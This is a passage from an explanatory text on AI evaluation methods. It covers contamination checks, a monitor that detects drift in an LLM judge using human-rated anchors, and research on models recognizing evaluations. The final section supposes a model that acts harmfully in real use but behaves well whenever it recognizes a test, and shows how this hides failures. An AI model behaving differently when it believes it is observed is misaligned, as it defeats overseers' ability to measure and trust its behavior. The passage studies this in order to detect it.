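False alarms are possible if the published order is not arbitrary. If a test lists its questions by topic, for example, each question helps to predict the next, and a model that has never encountered the test will still assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues could rule this out in their experiment by shuffling each test set before adding it to the training data, but an auditor of an existing model cannot. The auditor also needs log probabilities for a supplied text, which many commercial services do not provide. Even when an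 alarm is correct, the auditor cannot tell from it how many points the contamination added to the score.

### When the judge changes

Many companies use one language model to score the replies of another. If the provider updates the judge, the score can fall even though the product is as good as before. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the product by using anchors, a fixed set of replies that people have already rated. The current judge scores one anchor at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect the anchors, so if their scores shift by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

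Li's monitor runs one e-process on the product's scores and another on the anchors. For each anchor, the second one uses the gap

g = (judge's score − human rating + 1) / 2

where scores and ratings lie between 0 and 1. Before monitoring starts, the original judge marks every anchor, which gives a baseline average gap. To detect a harsher judge, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × (baseline − g) after each anchor, where λ is a stake based on earlier gaps. A second bet with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge.

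If the anchors raise an alarm before the product monitor, or within a set number of items after it, the shift counts as a change in the judge. If only the product monitor raises an alarm, it counts as a change in the product. The waiting period is needed because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product monitor may raise its alarm first.

Li tested this on ratings of assistant replies and of summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. The judge changed after item 300, or not at all. In one condition, a newer Gemini model replaced the original judge and raised most scores slightly, by at most 0.07. The table compares three detectors that used the same anchor scores:

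| Detector | False alarms, replies | False alarms, summaries | New judge detected, replies | New judge detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test at 0.05 | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, tuned on streams without a change | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The rolling z-test compares a window of recent gaps with the baseline after every new anchor. Li calls it the industry default but cites no survey of what companies do. The test's false alarms accumulate, like those of a fixed test repeated every day. The e-process kept its false alarms low but was slow, typically needing about 500 items after the change to detect the new judge.

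A stricter scoring prompt was a harder case because it lowered the scores and could trigger the product monitor. With 200 anchors, one marked for every five items, and a waiting period of 300 items, the monitor correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of replies and in all 120 streams of summaries. This result depended on the number of anchors. In a test with an artificial change of judge, 50 anchors, with one marked for every 20 items, made the check on the judge too slow, and the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams of replies.

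When the judge and the product change together, the monitor reports only the change in the judge. Li argues that the product's scores mean little once the judge has changed. The anchors also have less power to detect a change that affects the judge on only one topic, and their human ratings can go out of date if the company's standards change.

The human ratings are not strictly necessary for detecting a change. They stay fixed, so any shift in the average gap comes from the judge's scores. Subtracting the human ratings cancels some of the variation between anchors, but subtracting the original judge's scores would probably cancel more, for the same reason that pairing helps with test questions. The human ratings are useful for judging whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one.

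### Models that recognize a test

A team may rule out all these problems and still be wrong about how the model behaves in use, because test prompts and real requests come from different distributions. For example, test questions tend to be tidy and self-contained, while customers leave things out and change their minds. A domain classifier could probably distinguish test prompts from real requests, and the model under test might be able to as well.

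*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) measured this ability by asking language models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from an evaluation or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. A simple human baseline reached 0.92. Both the models and the people recognized tests more easily in transcripts of a model acting as an agent, for example by browsing the web, than in ordinary chats. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

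A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. Needham and colleagues asked the models directly, so their result shows that the transcripts contain usable clues, but not that a model uses those clues when nobody asks. If a model does, its test results can be badly misleading.

Suppose a model does something harmful in response to 2% of real requests of a certain kind, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of the test prompts, its expected failure rate on the test is only 0.2%. A test with 500 prompts then has a 37% chance of finding no failures at all. The usual calculation from zero failures gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.6%, less than a third of the true rate on real requests. If the model recognizes every test prompt, the team will find no failures however many prompts it tries, and the upper limit will move closer to zero as it adds more.

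The interval is correct for prompts like those in the test, but it is a mistake to apply it to real requests. Reweighting the test by topic, as the bank did for online payments, would not help, because the model would still respond differently to the same question in the test and in real use.

A team can check whether a model reacts to signs that it is being tested by changing only those signs. The team takes real requests, with permission and with personal details removed, and rewrites each one to look like a benchmark question while asking for the same thing. A paired test can then detect differences in the model's behavior between the two versions. Finding no difference doesn't rule out a reaction, because the model may recognize both versions as tests or respond to a clue that the team left in both.
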